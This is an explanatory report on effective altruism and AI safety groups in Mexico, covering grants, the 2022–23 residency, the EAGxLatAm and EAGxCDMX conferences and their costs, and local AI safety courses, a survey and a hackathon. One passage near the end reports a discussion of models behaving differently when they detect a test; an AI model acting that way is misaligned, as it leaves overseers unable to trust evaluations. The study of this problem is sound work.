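# Effective altruism and AI safety groups in Mexico City, and the EAGxLatAm 2023 conference

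## How did an effective altruism community form in Mexico City?

Effective altruism (EA) is a movement whose members use evidence and reasoning to find the ways of helping others that do the most good, and act on them. They rank problems by how many lives are at stake, how few people already work on them and how much extra work would help. At the *Spring 2026 General Meeting* (2026) of Effective Altruism at UCLA, student organisers urged newcomers to also care about people far away and people in the future.

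AI safety became one of the movement's causes in large part because of concern for future people. AI safety is research and policy work meant to prevent serious harm from AI systems, including the loss of human control over them. Losing control could affect everyone alive and everyone born later, and few people were working on the problem when effective altruists took it up. In *Aparta la fecha*, the organisers of the 2026 Mexico City conference list AI alongside global health and development, animal welfare and extreme poverty.

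The Centre for Effective Altruism (CEA) supports local groups and funds the EAGx conferences, which local organisers run with its help. Mexico City's conference was called EAGxLatAm in 2023 and 2024 and has been called EAGxCDMX since 2025 (CDMX stands for Ciudad de México). Effective altruists call a city a hub when enough of them live or work there for others to move there or visit. London and the San Francisco Bay Area are hubs, and in 2022 a few organisers hoped to make Mexico City one.

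### Before 2021

Spanish-speaking effective altruists were around long before they had much of a community. In *The Spanish-Speaking Effective Altruism community is awesome*, Jaime Sevilla (2022), who directs the AI research group Epoch, recalled scattered efforts in Spain, Argentina and elsewhere that he had seen as an insider. The groups did not last, but they brought in some capable people, including Pablo Melchor, who founded the Spanish donation platform Ayuda Efectiva, and Juan García, who researches how to feed people after a global catastrophe.

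The volunteers knew this and tried to fix it. Community builders, who start and run local groups, occasionally met online to discuss the situation. The Argentine and Spanish groups merged their workspaces on Slack, a chat service, and *EA Updates for May 2021* (2021) directed Spanish speakers to a shared one called "Altruismo Eficaz y Racionalidad". According to Sevilla, nothing worked for long because nobody had the job of looking after the community.

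The person who made that diagnosis had since seen paid coordinators do well, so hindsight may have made the explanation seem simpler than it was. It does fit the order of events, though. The chat workspace and the meetings already existed in early 2021, but no one was yet paid for their time.

### The 2021 coordination grant

In the summer of 2021, Sandra Malagón and Laura González Salmerón applied to the EA Infrastructure Fund to be paid as coordinators. The fund uses pooled donations to pay for work that supports the effective altruism movement itself. *May-August 2021* (Daniel, Shlegeris and colleagues, 2021) records a twelve-month grant of $43,308 to "coordinate and grow the EA Spanish speakers community and its projects". Both would work part-time, and their combined hours equalled 1.125 full-time posts, so the grant came to about $38,500 per full-time post for the year.

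The timing helped, because the fund had only started considering applications from local and national groups outside the select places covered by CEA's own grants programme in May 2021. The fund was also growing very fast. Its managers expected to give away more than $5 million in 2021, over 2.7 times the 2020 total, and they approved 71% of the applications they evaluated in the May–August round. They assessed organisers by talking to them and reading their plans, so the award is evidence that they liked the plan, but not yet that it worked.

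The sum was small given that Malagón and González had a whole language to cover. In the same list, $46,800 went to one full-time organiser for virtual and Boston-based activities and some biosecurity research.

*September-December 2021* (Daniel, Hutchinson and colleagues, 2022) reports $85,000 for Ayuda Efectiva, which maintained the movement's website for Spain and its Spanish newsletter, and $4,500 for equipment for Adriana Arauzo, whose plans included work for the Spanish-speaking community.

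### What the coordinators produced

Their main tool was the introductory fellowship, a course of several weeks in which a small group reads and discusses the movement's basic ideas. According to Sevilla, by December 2022 the coordinators had run about 40 online cohorts in Spanish and reached about 150 people, an average of fewer than four per cohort. University groups in Bogotá and Santiago grew out of these cohorts, thanks largely to four local organisers.

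The coordinators also ran two camps, one in Mexico and one in Colombia, which they advertised widely at universities. The camps reached about 80 people, about 10 of whom became highly engaged members of the community. Meanwhile, González led the translation of the *EA Handbook*, the movement's standard introductory reader. Activity on the shared Slack also rose to seven times its 2020 level.

Sevilla labelled the post "fanboying and biased", said it leaned towards the part of the community he knew, and later disclosed a personal connection to one of the organisers. Several organisers gave feedback on the draft. The head counts are still probably about right, since the people who had run the courses and camps read them before publication. "Highly engaged" is a much less precise measure, because Sevilla did not define it. He also did not say how many of the 150 finished the course.

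It is even harder to tell how much of the growth the grant caused. The Slack comparison starts in 2020, a year before the grant, so some of the rise may be due to the volunteers. Effective altruism in general also boomed in 2021 and 2022, attracting more money and attention, so a Spanish-speaking community would likely have grown somewhat without coordinators. But it probably would not have run 40 cohorts, because somebody has to recruit the participants, find facilitators and set the dates.

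### EA México and the hub plan

By the end of 2022, Mexico had its own organisers. Claudette Salinas, a law student, and Michelle Bruno, who worked on biosecurity, led EA México with support from the two coordinators. The group was young, and that December it was still waiting to hear whether it would receive grants to fund it through 2023.

In August, Malagón (2022) announced in *Mexico EA Fellowship* that about 35 effective altruists at a time would live and work in Mexico City from 1 November 2022 to 30 January 2023. The case for Mexico City was that food and transport were cheap, and most visitors from the United States, Europe and Latin America could enter and work remotely without a visa. Malagón admitted that language was a drawback, since only about one in ten Mexicans speaks English. In response to worries about crime, Malagón compared homicide rates in the city's central boroughs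 with those of Chicago and Los Angeles.

The most important part of the plan for a local community was the community building expected of the visitors. In return for a free room and a desk, the organisers asked each fellow to spend four to eight hours a month giving talks at universities, mentoring younger fellows and helping at student camps. With 20 fellows staying the full three months, that comes to between 80 and 160 hours a month, which two local leaders could hardly have supplied themselves. The FTX Future Fund's regranting programme funded the residency.

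### The rationalists down the road

By then, a separate group called ACX/CDMX was meeting in the city. It is named partly after *Astral Codex Ten*, Scott Alexander's blog, whose readers hold meetups around the world. Its members call themselves aspiring rationalists, meaning people who try to reason with fewer mistakes. Rationalists and effective altruists overlap a good deal elsewhere, and both have long been interested in AI risk, but the Mexico City group's announcements were about reading and talking.

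ACX/CDMX Group (2022) posted its first listed meetup on 11 October 2022 and already described the meetings as fortnightly, so the group may be a little older. The plan was for attendees to discuss an article, then each share a weird idea they believed in and explain why. Newcomers needed no background. By its fourth listed meetup, the group had reached chapters 7 to 9 of *Gödel, Escher, Bach*, Douglas Hofstadter's book about minds, formal systems and self-reference. The group was still meeting in spring 2024, when it invited people to the Cafebrería El Péndulo, a bookshop café.

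### The FTX collapse

FTX was a large cryptocurrency exchange whose founder, Sam Bankman-Fried, had become one of effective altruism's biggest donors. The Future Fund (2022), which described itself as one of FTX's philanthropic arms, made grants and investments "to improve humanity's long-term prospects" and tested new ways of giving money away quickly. One of these was regranting, in which the fund gave budgets to outside people, who chose the recipients.

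FTX failed in November 2022. On November 10, ten days into the Mexico City residency, the Future Fund's whole team resigned. They wrote in an open letter, quoted in CoinDesk's *FTX's 'Effective Altruism' Future Fund Team Resigns* (2022), that there were "many committed grants that the Future Fund will be unable to honor". The fund had committed about $160 million in total, according to Longterm Wiki, an online reference work.

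The residency in Mexico City continued until the end of January, but without its planned outreach. In a comment under *Reflecting on the EA Mexico Residency Fellowship*, Malagón explained that effective altruists in much of the world had called off their outreach because of the scandal, so the team in Mexico City had cancelled all the community activities it had planned there. These included talks and student camps meant to connect the visitors with the city. Volunteers worked on activities for the fellows instead.

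The collapse also hurt several Spanish-speaking members of the network who had committed to a biosecurity project in Guatemala. The project depended on expected Future Fund money for its first year and a half.

### Early 2023: no coordinators

Malagón left the coordinator's post in early February 2023 and began designing online career programmes for Latin Americans. González also stepped down and took up other projects. EA México's two leaders had moved away from community building as well. Within about three months of the FTX collapse, the Spanish-speaking community had lost both of its coordinators, and Mexico City had nobody who could turn the residency into a lasting local group, which Sevilla had understood to be the residency's purpose.

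Sevilla reviewed the community's state in June 2023, in a very different tone from that of the previous December. The community had felt like a single group with a direction, but it now looked like a collection of separate projects, some lively and others languishing. Growth had stalled, and members had no organised support.

The evidence was activity on the shared Slack, which stopped growing at about the time Malagón left. Sevilla thought the lack of coordinators was a major reason, but warned readers to treat the link with caution because the FTX collapse and other scandals in the international movement happened in the same months. The end of the residency and the first EAGxLatAm in January could also explain the change, since a chat workspace would be expected to grow while people organise two large events and level off afterwards. Slack activity alone is not enough to separate these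 causes. Still, the return to something like the situation before 2021 is consistent with Sevilla's earlier view that the community fades when nobody has the job of running it.

When a reader asked what would make the community healthier, Sevilla talked about working conditions. He thought many projects started without good governance and left their members exposed when conflicts arose. He said grants gave community builders little job security or care, and that people applying for jobs or money inside the movement found it especially hard to speak publicly about bad experiences. He wanted community builders around the world to set up a non-profit structure that would give them explicit rights as workers, mental healthcare and a competent human resources department. He also wanted someone to at least consider these problems before anyone pushed for more growth.

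Sevilla did not expect it to happen, since he knew of nobody both trusted and available to take it on and saw little appetite for more organised efforts. The reader thanked him, and the exchange ended without a reply from CEA or any funder. Sevilla gave no count of badly run projects, so the concern rests on his own experience. The point about job security is easier to check against the 2021 list, where several of the local organising grants were salaries of six or twelve months for named individuals.

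### Who is active now

The conference continued in Mexico City. *EAGxLATAM 2024 Retrospective* lists Salinas on the organising team, along with Hugo Ikta and Miguel Alvarado, who had both worked on the residency. Ikta was still an organiser two years later, when the team invited people to the capital for the fourth year running (*¡Las aplicaciones continúan abiertas para el EAGxCDMX!*, García, Ikta and colleagues, 2026). The conference changed its name in 2025 partly to support the community in Mexico, according to *EAGxCDMX 2025 Retrospective* (Ikta, Aguilar and colleagues, 2025).

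It is harder to establish which groups meet during the rest of the year. In December 2025, the EA Forum's *All Groups* directory had seven Mexican entries. Two of them, EA Mexico and EA Universidades México, gave Mexico City as their location. Three were in the state of Yucatán, and the other two were in Guadalajara and Querétaro. An entry can remain after its group no longer exists, and the entries for Querétaro, Guadalajara, EA Yucatan and EA Universidades Mérida show only that someone once registered a group.

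Effective Altruism UPY is based at the Universidad Politécnica de Yucatán (UPY), roughly 1,000 kilometres east of the capital. It consists of engineering students who study how disruptive technologies could solve systemic problems or make them worse for future generations. *EAGx CDMX 2025* (Valdivia, Pinelo and colleagues, 2025) reports that 34 of its members travelled to that year's conference: 22 students, 9 professionals and 3 professors. Of these, 28 had completed at least the introductory course, and 10 worked as volunteers. The group put its share of the attendance at 17.6%, but it was nearer 19% of the organisers' final count of 182 people.

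The students had prepared with workshops on career planning and holding useful one-to-one conversations. They had started an information security programme that January. They also ran the conference's meetup for effective altruists from across Mexico, which drew 20 to 30 people from several states. The university excused absences, but the group still wanted help with transport and rooms. This account comes from the members' own cheerful write-up, but it names the people and the activities, and no other Mexican group on the list has left a comparable record. The write-up dates from spring 2025, and in March 2026 the group's page showed no upcoming events.

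EA Universidades México hopes to build a national network of similar university groups, and it also uses the introductory fellowship to do so. Its project Red EA México is a website where people can find city, university and thematic groups and see how to join them. EA Universidades México appears to be active, but its size is unknown. In June 2026 its page listed no upcoming events or figures for how many students had taken the fellowship.

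EA Mexico, the old group for Mexico City and the country, advertised no meetings in March 2026. It may well hold some, since a small group can arrange a dinner in a chat without announcing it. According to its page, which directs people to Slack, its main activities are part of the wider Spanish-speaking community. The Slack was in use, since EAGxCDMX (2025) staff listed the "Altruismo Eficaz" workspace in their publicity report for the 2025 conference as one of the places where they had posted the dates and application deadline.

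## What did the residency and EAGxLatAm 2023 achieve, and at what cost?

The first EAGxLatAm took place on 6–8 January 2023, during the residency, which closed about three weeks later. The organisers judged both events mainly by the number of "connections" they produced. A connection is a new person an attendee would feel comfortable contacting afterwards.

### The residency's guests and its bill

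Malagón had planned for 20 fellows to stay all three months and for visitors to take turns in another 15 places, staying two to four weeks each. Instead, 11 fellows and 91 visitors came, from 25 countries. The organisers cancelled the planned community work, but the shortage of fellows would have cut it by almost half anyway.

The residency cost about $332,600, or $3,261 per guest. Housing cost $118,100, food $88,000, flights $58,900 and the office $41,900, and the remaining $25,700 or so went on activities and other expenses. The organisers also gave a weekly cost of $602 per guest without flights, which is the figure if all 35 places were full for all 13 weeks. They put the average stay at around four weeks, which would make that cost nearer $670.

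They counted 714 new connections and published two different figures for the cost per connection, $371 and $466. Only $466 equals the total cost divided by 714. Leaving out flights gives $383, so that does not explain the $371 figure.

About 40 of the 102 guests answered the survey. On average, they rated their likelihood of recommending the residency to a friend at 8.48 out of 10. Satisfaction with the choice of Mexico City was 95%, but it was only 65% for the housing and 57.5% for the food. Complaints about the housing included noise at night. Someone already staying in the building had warned about this in September 2022, commenting under Malagón's announcement that a nearby bar or club disturbed a few of the rooms.

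The organisers also found that 40% would consider moving to Mexico City for an established hub. This is weak support for the hub plan, because their interest depends on other people having moved there first. Another 30% valued the residency at more than $10,000, about three times the cost per guest, although nobody had to pay that amount.

### Was it good value for Mexico?

One participant thought the organisers had overstated the survey results by presenting the recommendation scores as a sign of satisfaction. This participant had given a high score because any friend would enjoy a month in Mexico City with flights and rent covered, but would have scored their own satisfaction lower.

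The main complaints were about money and purpose. The organisers had rented both the housing and the office in one of the city's most expensive districts. Most guests were not Mexican, and many had little contact with the Mexican members. The participant accepted some of the blame for not seeking those members out, but thought the organisers should have done more to introduce people. The same money could have employed eight full-time community builders in Latin America for a year, at $40,000 each.

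Malagón replied that the residency was meant to connect Latin Americans with effective altruists elsewhere, not to serve only the Mexican community. Malagón said it had done so, especially for people from poorer countries who could not easily have met them otherwise. Malagón agreed that the programme was expensive and that the team could have communicated better, but rejected the comparison with salaries, arguing that funders were paying for both kinds of work when the grant came through, so the residency had not taken anyone's job.

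Both were partly right about the residency's purpose. The original announcement listed contact between Latin Americans and the international community as a goal, but it also invited people to come and support the existing community. *EAGxLatinAmerica 2023*, the conference's official page, gave the residency's aim as "kickstarting an EA Hub in the city". Participants therefore had reason to expect to spend time with Mexican effective altruists.

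The salary comparison is fair as a guide to future spending. Its figure of $40,000 per salary was realistic, since the 2021 coordination grant had cost nearly as much per full-time post. Malagón was probably right that nobody faced this choice in 2022. But by the time the two were arguing, the FTX money and the community's paid coordinators were gone, so eight salaries would have been very attractive.

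Another reader asked what concrete actions had come out of the connections, but nobody answered. One small public product of the residency is a podcast that David Reinstein made from conversations he recorded during a stay there. Its first episode includes some discussion of AI safety careers.

### EAGxLatAm 2023

The conference took place at the Museo Casa de la Bola in Mexico City. *What Has EAGxLatAm 2023 Taught Us*, the organisers' own account (Ikta, Aristizábal and colleagues, 2023), reports 223 attendees from 30 countries, including 46 speakers. According to CEA's *Celebrating EAGxLatAm and EAGxIndia*, about 32% of attendees came from Mexico, 13% from the United States, 12% from Colombia, 7% from Brazil and 5% each from Chile and Spain.

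The conference had 61 talks, workshops and meetups, in English, Spanish and Portuguese. Subjects included animal welfare, mental health in Latin America, intimate partner violence, forecasting and an introduction to rationality in Spanish. One panel was on AI safety, with staff from OpenAI, Epoch, the research non-profit Redwood Research and Cambridge's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk. The philosopher Toby Ord answered questions by video about existential risks and what poorer countries could do about them, and a Spanish-language panel discussed global catastrophic risks. The AI safety panel is the only session in CEA's selection that was plainly about AI, though the subject may well have come up in Ord's session and the catastrophic risks panel.

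The organisers expected 350 people. They received only about 300 good applications, 283 people registered, and 60 did not attend. That no-show rate of 21% was about double what they had allowed for. They had already booked a venue for 350 and food for 300, on contracts that left little room to change the numbers.

Ikta and colleagues blamed themselves for much of this. The full team first met only six weeks before the event, applications opened late, and the organisers noticed the shortfall about a week before the deadline. They had also decided against advertising widely at universities because they wanted people who were already committed. The FTX collapse made things worse by forcing them to limit travel grants for people from outside the region.

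Holding the conference just after New Year caused the most harm to individual attendees. Staff who approved travel grants were on holiday, and several applicants heard nothing until the conference was over. They had to ask their families for money or cancel the trip. The organisers advised their successors to avoid dates between 20 December and 15 January.

The event cost $242,732, or $1,089 per attendee, excluding the organisers' pay. Travel grants took $115,884 and the venue and catering $98,524. Most of the rest went on hotel rooms for speakers, internet, hoodies, and photos and videos. The contractor had run many events of this size but knew nothing about effective altruism. It assumed the organisers wanted a prestigious venue, when they would have preferred a cheap one.

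Many attendees asked for more talks in Spanish. The organisers had chosen English for most sessions because it is the movement's common language, but some people could not follow them.

### What the attendees reported

Only 69 of the 223 attendees filled in the feedback survey. They rated their likelihood of recommending the conference at 9.08 out of 10 on average, higher than the average for any of the larger EA Global conferences that CEA ran in 2022. They made an average of 9.68 new connections each. The organisers applied these averages to all attendees, which may overstate the results if people who enjoyed the conference were more likely to respond.

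There is also a mistake somewhere in the published results. Ikta and colleagues wrote that 77% of participants made more than 10 connections and 16% made more than 20. So 16% made at least 21, and another 61% made at least 11. Even if the remaining 23% met nobody at all, the average would be:

0.16 × 21 + 0.61 × 11 = 10.07

That is already higher than 9.68, by more than rounding can explain. Perhaps the organisers also counted people who made exactly 10 or exactly 20 connections, but the figures would then barely be consistent, and only if nearly everyone else made hardly any. Either the average or the shares must be wrong, and an error in the average would also make the cost per connection wrong.

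Even a correct count of connections would show little about what happened next. A student organiser from Chile commented on CEA's post that Chilean students first met professional effective altruists from their own country at the conference. They later started a national group. The survey would count those meetings the same as a pleasant lunch conversation with someone the attendee never contacted again. Another attendee decided to work directly on AI safety after talking to two people, which would add at most two connections to the count.

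The count also does not show which people would have met anyway. Ikta and colleagues accepted that some connections are worth much more than others and proposed cost per connection only as a baseline. In the comments, Vaidehi Agarwalla suggested adjusting it for what would have happened without the event. The adjusted figure would be a better measure, but the organisers would have had to ask different questions to calculate it.

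### Did the conference become cheaper?

The second EAGxLatAm, in February 2024, moved to Universum, the science museum of the National Autonomous University of Mexico, and attracted 253 people. The third, in March 2025, attracted 182. The published costs per connection for the three conferences were $225, $83 and $70.5. The last figure is not directly comparable with the first two because the organisers changed the calculation in 2025 in two ways, which Ikta and colleagues explained in the footnotes to that year's report.

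One change was in how the reports counted connections. If Ana and Luis meet and each reports a new connection, multiplying the survey average by attendance counts their meeting twice. The 2023 and 2024 reports halved the total to correct for this. The 2025 report did not, because other EAGx conferences don't and because each person benefits from the meeting. Either method is reasonable, but halving the total doubles the cost per connection.

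The other change was to include the organisers' pay, which raises the cost. The 2025 conference spent $120,849, of which $36,135 was pay. Taking that out leaves $84,714, and the three years can then be compared without halving and without pay:

| | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Attendees | 223 | 253 | 182 |
| Average new connections per attendee | 9.68 | 12.1 | 9.42 |
| Total connections, not halved | 2,158 | 3,062 | 1,714 |
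| Spending without organisers' pay | $242,732 | $126,849 | $84,714 |
| **Comparable cost per connection** | **$112** | **$41** | **$49** |
| Published cost per connection | $225 | $83 | $70.5 |

Spending per connection fell by almost two-thirds between 2023 and 2024, from about $112 ($242,732 ÷ 2,158) to $41 ($126,849 ÷ 3,062), and then rose by about a fifth to $49 ($84,714 ÷ 1,714).

With pay included in both years, the cost per connection still rose, from about $56 in 2024 to $70.5 in 2025. The $56 is based on the 2025 report, which gives the 2024 cost as $676 per attendee. The original accounts gave $501, and the difference is presumably pay.

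The 2024 conference cost much less because venue and catering fell from $98,524 to about $36,000, and travel grants fell by almost $34,000. The organisers also spent nearly $500 on online advertising aimed at residents of Mexico City, who needed no travel money, and it brought in 23 people. Attendees rated the food below 5 out of 10, but the average recommendation score barely changed, at 9.0. Most of the first conference's spending on its venue and meals therefore apparently did little to improve attendees' opinion of it.

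Attendees also made more new contacts in 2024. The organisers ran longer days with fewer talks and set aside time for networking. Jay Muñoz, who had worked on admissions and remembered most of the applicants, recommended people for each attendee to meet.

In 2025, spending per attendee, excluding pay, fell again, from $501 to $465. The cost per connection rose from $41 to $49 only because the average attendee made fewer connections. The survey had 60 responses that year, so a few people who made unusually many connections could shift the average, and the increase is weak evidence of a real change.

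It also reverses under a stricter measure, the number of connections attendees considered impactful. The average rose from 4.75 in the 2024 survey to 5.22 in the 2025 survey. The same spending comes to about $106 per impactful connection in 2024 and $89 in 2025. The smaller conference may have produced fewer connections but more useful ones, though attendees were judging people they had just met.

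The residency compares badly with the conference on any of these figures. Its organisers compared their $466 per connection with the conference's $225 and argued, plausibly, that people who had lived together for weeks knew each other better. But 714 connections among 102 guests is exactly seven each, which suggests that they multiplied a survey average by the number of guests and did not halve the result. If so, the comparable conference figure is $112, and a residency connection cost about four times as much.

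### From EAGxLatAm to EAGxCDMX

The new name in 2025 reflected a decision to stop bringing the whole region to one conference. CEA reduced travel support for Mexico City and used the money to help fund several events in Latin America, including a new one in Brazil. Travel spending in Mexico City fell from $82,173 to $40,450. Around 50 applicants cancelled for lack of funding, which would explain most of the drop in attendance if all of them would otherwise have come.

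Ikta and colleagues had hoped more people from Mexico would take those places. They admitted they had started advertising too late and that some early advertisements made little sense to people unfamiliar with effective altruism. Still, 17% of attendees had heard about the conference through the social media campaign, which had a budget of only $683.

The Brazilian conference, *EAGxSãoPaulo 2025*, followed on 22–24 August. Its organisers planned for 300 people, and its topics included AI safety and governance. *Announcing EAGx São Paulo* described it as the second effective altruism conference in Brazil and the first international one. The Mexico City team believed that several events would create more connections across Latin America than one large one. That seems likely for people who could not afford to fly to Mexico, but Chileans and Colombians who used to meet there may now see less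 of each other.

Even smaller events were spreading too. Sargent (2025), in *EA Summit*, reported that a one-day meeting in Santiago, Chile, cost $195 for each of its 87 attendees. EAGxCDMX cost $664 per attendee that year, including pay, or about $221 for each of its three days, so the Santiago format was not much cheaper per day. *A reflection on EA Global London* put the net cost of that much larger 2025 conference at about $850 per attendee.

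As the conference shifted towards local attendees, it also used more Spanish. Close to half of the 2024 programme was in Spanish, and the organisers translated every document except the application form. In 2025, Spanish became the default language for communication, and 67% of talks were in Spanish. Some attendees found the sessions too introductory, which is hard to avoid at a conference that is also trying to recruit beginners.

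AI remained part of later conferences. For 2024, the organisers scheduled a talk by the law professor Peter Salib on regulating AI for human safety. *EAGxCDMX 2026*, the official page for the fourth conference, lists researchers and professionals working on the safe development of AI among the people attendees could expect to meet.

The organisers had also begun to worry that aiming for many connections would make them shallow. In 2024 they set out to check, three months after the conference, whether 80% of participants had been in contact within the past month with someone they met there. The 2025 report gives no result for that check, and instead includes a plan to find out how long the 2025 connections last.

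The 2026 conference was due to return to Universum on 20–22 March. García and colleagues planned for 50–65% of the content to be in Spanish, slightly less than the year before, and asked applicants to have spent at least 10 hours on effective altruism material. Travel funding was again limited. No attendance, spending or survey figures for the event appear to be public. CEA's EAGx team published *Celebrating 10 years of EAGx* (2026) about six weeks later. It gives a total of more than 24,500 attendees across 85 events worldwide, but no separate figure for Mexico City.

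## How do people in Mexico study and work on AI safety?

Some programmes in Mexico have dealt only with AI, unlike the residency and the conferences, which covered many subjects. The most expensive was a two-month fellowship in Mexico City. Most later programmes took place in Mérida, the capital of Yucatán, where a few volunteers and students organised a course, a survey and half of a two-city hackathon.

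### The AI Futures Fellowship in Mexico City

*Announcing the ITAM AI Futures Fellowship* (AmAristizabal and Fernandez, July 2023) describes an eight-week programme on catastrophic and existential risks from advanced AI, scheduled for January and February 2024. The Instituto Tecnológico Autónomo de México (ITAM), a private university in Mexico City, was the host.

Students and people early in their careers could apply from any country. The organisers expected most fellows to be between the end of a first degree and a postdoctoral post. They did not require experience with machine learning, so people interested in AI governance, the part of AI safety concerned with laws, standards, institutions and company policy, could also apply.

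Each fellow would agree on a project with a mentor at the start and normally write a research report on a specific problem. A fellow could instead learn about a topic and summarise it. Suggested topics included interpretability, which examines a model's internals to work out how it produces its answers, and compute governance, which concerns control over the chips needed to build advanced AI.

Mentors would give about an hour a week, mostly to help define the project, read drafts and introduce the fellow to other people. They would receive $1,000, or about $125 an hour if they kept to the suggested time. They could work from abroad, which mattered because few experienced AI safety researchers lived in Mexico. The programme's staff would help with time management, motivation and wellbeing.

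The fellows were to work alongside visiting researchers in an office in La Condesa, a central neighbourhood. Visitors would get a desk and weekday lunches but would usually pay for their own travel and housing. Like the residency, the plan would bring foreigners to the city for the winter, but it gave the fellows a supervised research project to finish.

Open Philanthropy, a large funder of AI safety work, recommended a $390,155 grant to Ángela Aristizábal for a global research programme on catastrophic AI risks at ITAM. This was more than the whole residency had cost. The grant page does not name the fellowship, but the host and subject match, so the money was very likely for it.

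It is much less clear what the money produced. There appears to be no public list of the 2024 fellows, no collection of their reports and no announcement of a second edition. The fellows may well have written good reports that are hard to trace, because people often publish such work without mentioning the programme that supported it. But the available evidence covers only what was planned, so outsiders cannot use it to judge whether the fellowship was worth its cost.

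### Courses and reading groups in Spanish

The Yucatán course was much simpler. Its members met weekly to discuss important papers as well as material from BlueDot Impact, which offers free AI safety courses. Silvia Fernández, of the public research centre CentroGeo, and Ángel Tenorio, of AI Safety México, proposed the course and led the meetings. AI Safety México is a volunteer group that runs courses and research projects. *Comunidades & Organizaciones*, a directory of Latin American AI safety groups, lists Tenorio as a senior software engineer.

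A course like this needs little more than a reading list, a room and somebody willing to prepare each week, but it depends heavily on the people who lead it. Tenorio also co-led an online course, *ENAIS AI Safety Collab 2026 Winter Spanish Edition*, in February and March 2026 with Osmani, a facilitator in Spain. The part-time course was open to Spanish speakers of any level, wherever they lived, and covered AI capabilities, risks, strategies and governance. People in Mexico City could take part without a local group, although they would not meet their fellow students in person.

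AI Safety UPY, a student group at the polytechnic university in Yucatán, set up an internship called RAISE, in which data engineering students worked with ARENA 3.0, a curriculum that teaches the programming skills used in AI safety research. Pacheco, Polanco and Saralet_cr (2026) recalled in *AI Safety Guide for TRUE Beginners by TRUE beginners* that the number of unfamiliar concepts overwhelmed them. They concentrated on one chapter, "Transformers from scratch", in which students build a version of GPT-2, an early language model from OpenAI.

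A transformer is the type of neural network behind modern chatbots. It splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and turns each token into a list of numbers. A mechanism called self-attention determines how much each token should draw on the others. Finally, the model assigns a probability to every possible next token. Building a transformer by hand helps prepare people for interpretability research, because researchers have to know what the parts do before they can study how a trained model uses them.

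The students wrote a guide for other beginners, in Spanish and English, based on what they had learned. It correctly explains a distinction that confuses many newcomers. Some forms of self-attention can use the whole text, while causal attention can use only the current token and earlier ones. GPT-2 uses causal attention because it would otherwise have access to the words it is supposed to predict.

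Other parts of the guide are wrong. Pacheco and colleagues described a "safety layer" that checks every answer at the end of the process, but GPT-2 has no such layer. Chatbots mostly learn to refuse harmful requests through further training, and some companies add separate filters around the model. A reader of the guide could conclude that a built-in checkpoint already solves much of the AI safety problem. Mistakes like this are why a study group benefits from having a more experienced person read its drafts.

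The students' best advice in the guide is to start with the logic of the data and the processes instead of trying to master every formula. That is sensible for an internship, though anyone who wants to do technical research will have to return to the mathematics.

In 2026 AI Safety México also discussed the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, which more than 100 experts wrote, led by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio. Members looked for uncertainties, worries and opportunities from a Latin American point of view. The discussion was to prepare for SALA, a Latin American AI event, where one member put the group's questions to researchers from companies and non-profits.

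One question was about a passage in the report saying that models may behave differently when they detect a test. If they do, good test results are weak evidence of how they will behave in ordinary use. The member, whose undergraduate thesis was on model evaluation, asked Vincent Mai of the AI safety non-profit LawZero about possible solutions. Mai described some fairly simple techniques for revealing this behavior but said researchers were still looking for stronger ones. Another question, to David Fleet of Google DeepMind, was about deepfakes, and Fleet mentioned hidden markers that help people trace AI-generated content.

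The discussion was a good use of a reading group because members arrived at the event with specific questions for people who could answer them. But it was a single discussion before one event, and there is no sign of a regular schedule. People who want regular contact across the region can join the directory of a network founded in 2025. *LANAIS Latin American Network for AI Safety Kick-off* introduced the network as a response to isolated and underfunded efforts.

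### The Yucatán survey

The weekly course led to a small research project. One of the course readings, *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, surveyed AI researchers internationally on the pace of progress and its risks. Fernández proposed a pilot version of the survey for Yucatán, and CentroGeo and UPY created two-month internships for two students, Janeth Valdivia and Valeria Ramírez.

The interns chose and translated questions with Fernández and Tenorio. The core of the questionnaire came from the original survey, and its topics included the causes of AI progress, how worried people were about various scenarios over the next 30 years, and whether society should prioritize AI safety research more than it does now. Valdivia added a section on how people saw AI safety in Mexico, with attention to local social and economic conditions.

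Thirty-six students, professors and researchers answered. Most were from UPY, and the others came from institutions such as the Center for Research in Mathematics, the research institute CINVESTAV and the mathematics faculty of the Universidad Autónoma de Yucatán. The team reported a consensus in favour of government regulation and a specialised AI safety agency for Mexico, but its public summary gives no percentages, so it is unclear how many respondents agreed.

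Even with exact percentages, the survey could not show what Mexicans think. If the 36 had been a random sample, the 95% margin of error for an evenly divided question would have been:

1.96 × √(0.5 × 0.5 ÷ 36) ≈ 0.16

So a result of 50% would have been compatible with anything from about 34% to 66% in the wider population. The sample was also not random. Most respondents came from a university with an active AI safety community, and people who already cared about the subject were probably more willing to answer.

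The survey had 36 respondents, too few for a serious comparison with the international results. It is more useful for its stated main purpose, testing the questions before a larger national survey, because 36 people are enough to reveal a confusing translation or a question that everyone answers the same way.

Valdivia submitted a paper to COMIA, a Mexican AI congress. One reviewer called it a much-needed initiative and suggested a larger sample or follow-up interviews. Another criticised the small sample and asked how the team had checked that the questions were reliable and valid. The congress accepted the paper as a poster, to be published later in a journal of the Instituto Politécnico Nacional. The submission did not include Ramírez's separate report because the team had no time to combine the two.

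### Watching the official gazette

AI Safety México also helped with VIGÍA, a policy project by Max Pinelo and Pilar Moncada. VIGÍA monitors the *Diario Oficial de la Federación*, the gazette where the Mexican government publishes laws and regulations, for anything that involves AI.

VIGÍA's *Government AI Impact Assessment* looks for implicit mentions of AI as well as explicit ones. A rule about automated decisions, for example, can affect AI systems without naming them. The project then assigns each finding to one of 15 risk categories, looks for gaps in the regulations, estimates severity and recommends a response. The categories include discrimination, job losses, autonomous weapons and a gradual loss of human control over AI. They are adapted from two 2023 documents, one from the British government.

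Deciding what counts as an implicit mention of AI is the difficult step. Two careful readers could disagree about whether a regulation on digital public services concerns AI, and someone who interprets the term broadly would find many more gaps. VIGÍA is aimed at legislators, researchers and journalists, but its introduction gives no example of a legislator who has used it. For now, VIGÍA is better evidence that volunteers in Mexico can do regular governance work than that they have changed any policy.

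### The June 2026 hackathon

In the largest of these activities, AI Safety México ran two sites of the Global South AI Safety Hackathon on 19–21 June 2026. Apart Research, which runs AI safety research events, coordinated the hackathon across Latin America, Africa and the Asia-Pacific region. Teams had 48 hours to write a four- to eight-page report on AI security, technical AI safety, responsible AI or AI governance.

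*Running two AI Safety hackathon hubs in Mexico* (AI Safety México, Montalvo and colleagues, 2026) reports that 106 people registered and 65 attended: 44 in Mérida, 18 in Guadalajara and 3 online. They submitted 19 projects. Most participants were students or early in their careers. Only a handful had even informal experience of AI safety, and none had done research in the field.

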